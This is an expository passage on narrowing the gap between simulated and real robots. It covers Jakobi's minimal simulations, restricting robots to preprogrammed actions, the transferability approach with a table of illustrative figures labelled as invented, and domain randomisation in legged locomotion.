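Minimal simulations run fast because they leave much out. Jakobi used one to evolve Khepera controllers for the road sign task, in which the robot turns towards the side where it passed a light. According to Meyer and colleagues, this took about 1,000 generations, and the controllers then did the task well on the real robot. Another Khepera controller evolved in a minimal simulation pushed a ball into a goal as well on the real robot as in simulation. The Sussex group also used a minimal simulation to evolve new controllers for their camera robot, under much noisier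 lighting than in the original triangle experiment.

Jakobi and colleagues write that reliably fit controllers will "almost certainly transfer into reality", provided the variation is right. The designer has to choose that variation, and Floreano and Urzelai object that choosing suitable noise requires knowing in advance what will make the solution fail. Jakobi's second step partly answers this, because the designer can vary every feature outside the base set without knowing which ones the search would exploit. But the designer still has to notice that a feature exists before varying it. A programmer who doesn't realise that a simulated foot sinks into the floor before the contact code responds, for example, won't think of varying how far it sinks.

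The method can also remove good surprises. The arm with the disabled gripper succeeded because its fingers gave way under pressure. If a designer had left this effect out of the base set and made the fingers give way in only some trials, the search would have favored controllers that didn't rely on it, even if the real gripper's fingers always gave way.

### Limiting what the robot can do

Duarte and colleagues list three other ways to narrow the reality gap: recording the real robot's sensors and using the recordings in the simulator, adding a moderate amount of noise, and continuing evolution on the real robot for a few generations. They used the first two. They sampled eight sensors from two robots, and in each trial the simulator randomly assigned these recordings to the simulated robot's sensors.

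Their own proposal was to restrict the robot's actions. The evolved network could only make the robot follow a wall, turn 90 degrees left or turn 90 degrees right. The researchers had programmed these actions by hand and checked that they worked on the real e-puck. They compared these networks with ones that controlled the wheels directly, in 30 runs of each kind.

| Network controls | Average success in simulation, all 30 runs | Best five in simulation | The same five on the real robot |
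|---|---|---|---|
| Preprogrammed actions | 87% | 98% | 95% |
| Wheels directly | 42% | 79% | 81% |

The preprogrammed actions clearly made the task easier to evolve. The evidence that they also narrowed the reality gap is much weaker, because neither group lost much on average when it moved to hardware. One of the five networks with direct control dropped from 79 to 56 per cent, but with only 16 real trials for each controller, part of that drop could be chance.

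Restricting a network's actions should prevent some simulator exploits altogether. A network that can only follow walls and make slow turns cannot vibrate across the floor. But the restriction also rules out useful behaviour. Some of the networks with direct control cut corners and finished sooner, while the restricted networks had to stop and turn on the spot.

### Predicting which controllers will work on the real robot

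Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux took another approach. They left the simulator's faults in place and steered the search away from controllers that depend on them. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe this as making the search aware of the simulation's limits. The method, which they call the transferability approach, works roughly like this:

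1. The computer evolves controllers in simulation, and the experimenters run a few of them on the real robot.
2. They measure how much each one's behaviour on the robot differs from its behaviour in the simulator.
3. A statistical model uses these measurements to predict the difference for controllers that have never run on the robot.
4. Selection then uses two scores, simulated performance and predicted agreement with reality.
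5. From time to time, the experimenters test another controller on the robot and update the model.

The search keeps each controller unless another is at least as good on both scores and better on one, rather than adding the two scores together. The speeds below are invented.

| Controller | Simulated speed (cm/s) | Predicted difference on the real robot (cm/s) | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jittering feet | 40 | 38 | Yes |
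| Steady trot | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Uneven trot | 18 | 6 | No, the steady trot is better on both |
| Slow crawl | 12 | 1 | Yes |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The jittering robot survives because nothing else is as fast in simulation. The motionless robot survives because it behaves the same in simulation and in reality, and selecting for agreement alone would have favoured it. The experimenter therefore still has to choose among the surviving controllers, and here would probably take the steady trot.

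Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tried the method on an e-puck and a four-legged robot, and for each found controllers that performed well after about ten experiments on the physical robot. For comparison, Floreano and Mondada tested 8,000 controllers on the real Khepera over the 100 generations of their corridor experiment. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combined the method with a form of novelty search to collect many walking gaits in one run, with each gait competing mainly against similar ones.

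With so few real tests, the model's predictions are only guesses for controllers unlike any that have run on the robot, so a new kind of exploit may look safe until somebody tests it. A controller can also succeed on the robot without behaving as it did in simulation. Meyer and colleagues describe a Lego robot that explored an open area well in reality, although its path was significantly different from the simulated one. A strict measure of agreement between simulation and reality would have penalized the controller for that difference.

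### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation serves much the same purpose in reinforcement learning as Jakobi's third step did in evolution. The simulator varies quantities such as friction, mass or motor strength between trials. Today's simulators usually model far more of the robot than a minimal simulation does. Randomising only the physical quantities in them omits Jakobi's second step, which is to vary the features that exist only in the simulation.

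Varying the floor's friction may not stop a robot from gaining energy through a fault in the contact calculation, because the fault is there at every level of friction. Lupu and colleagues got rid of their jittering robot by correcting the simulated contact and slowing the simulated motors.

In the DrEureka tests, training with varied physics made the real robot 37 per cent faster than training with fixed physics and the same reward, although the fixed-physics policy already covered most of the track. Untested ranges led to dangerous movements, which fits Jakobi's warning about too much variation.

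Domain randomisation was still the usual starting point for legged robots in 2025 and 2026, and much of the new work tried to make up for its limits. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* addresses the problem that designers randomise a fixed list of quantities, while the real robot may differ from the simulation in ways the list doesn't cover. Its method instead disturbs the forces at the simulated joints by amounts that depend on what the robot is doing. This can imitate a wider range of errors without the designer having to list them, but the designer still has to decide how strong the disturbances should be.

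Other researchers fit the simulator to measurements from the real robot, which reduces the need to guess a range. This works badly when the robot falls immediately, as the humanoid Digit did. Such a fall can still be useful in the transferability approach, which requires predicting only that a controller will fail on the real robot, not why.
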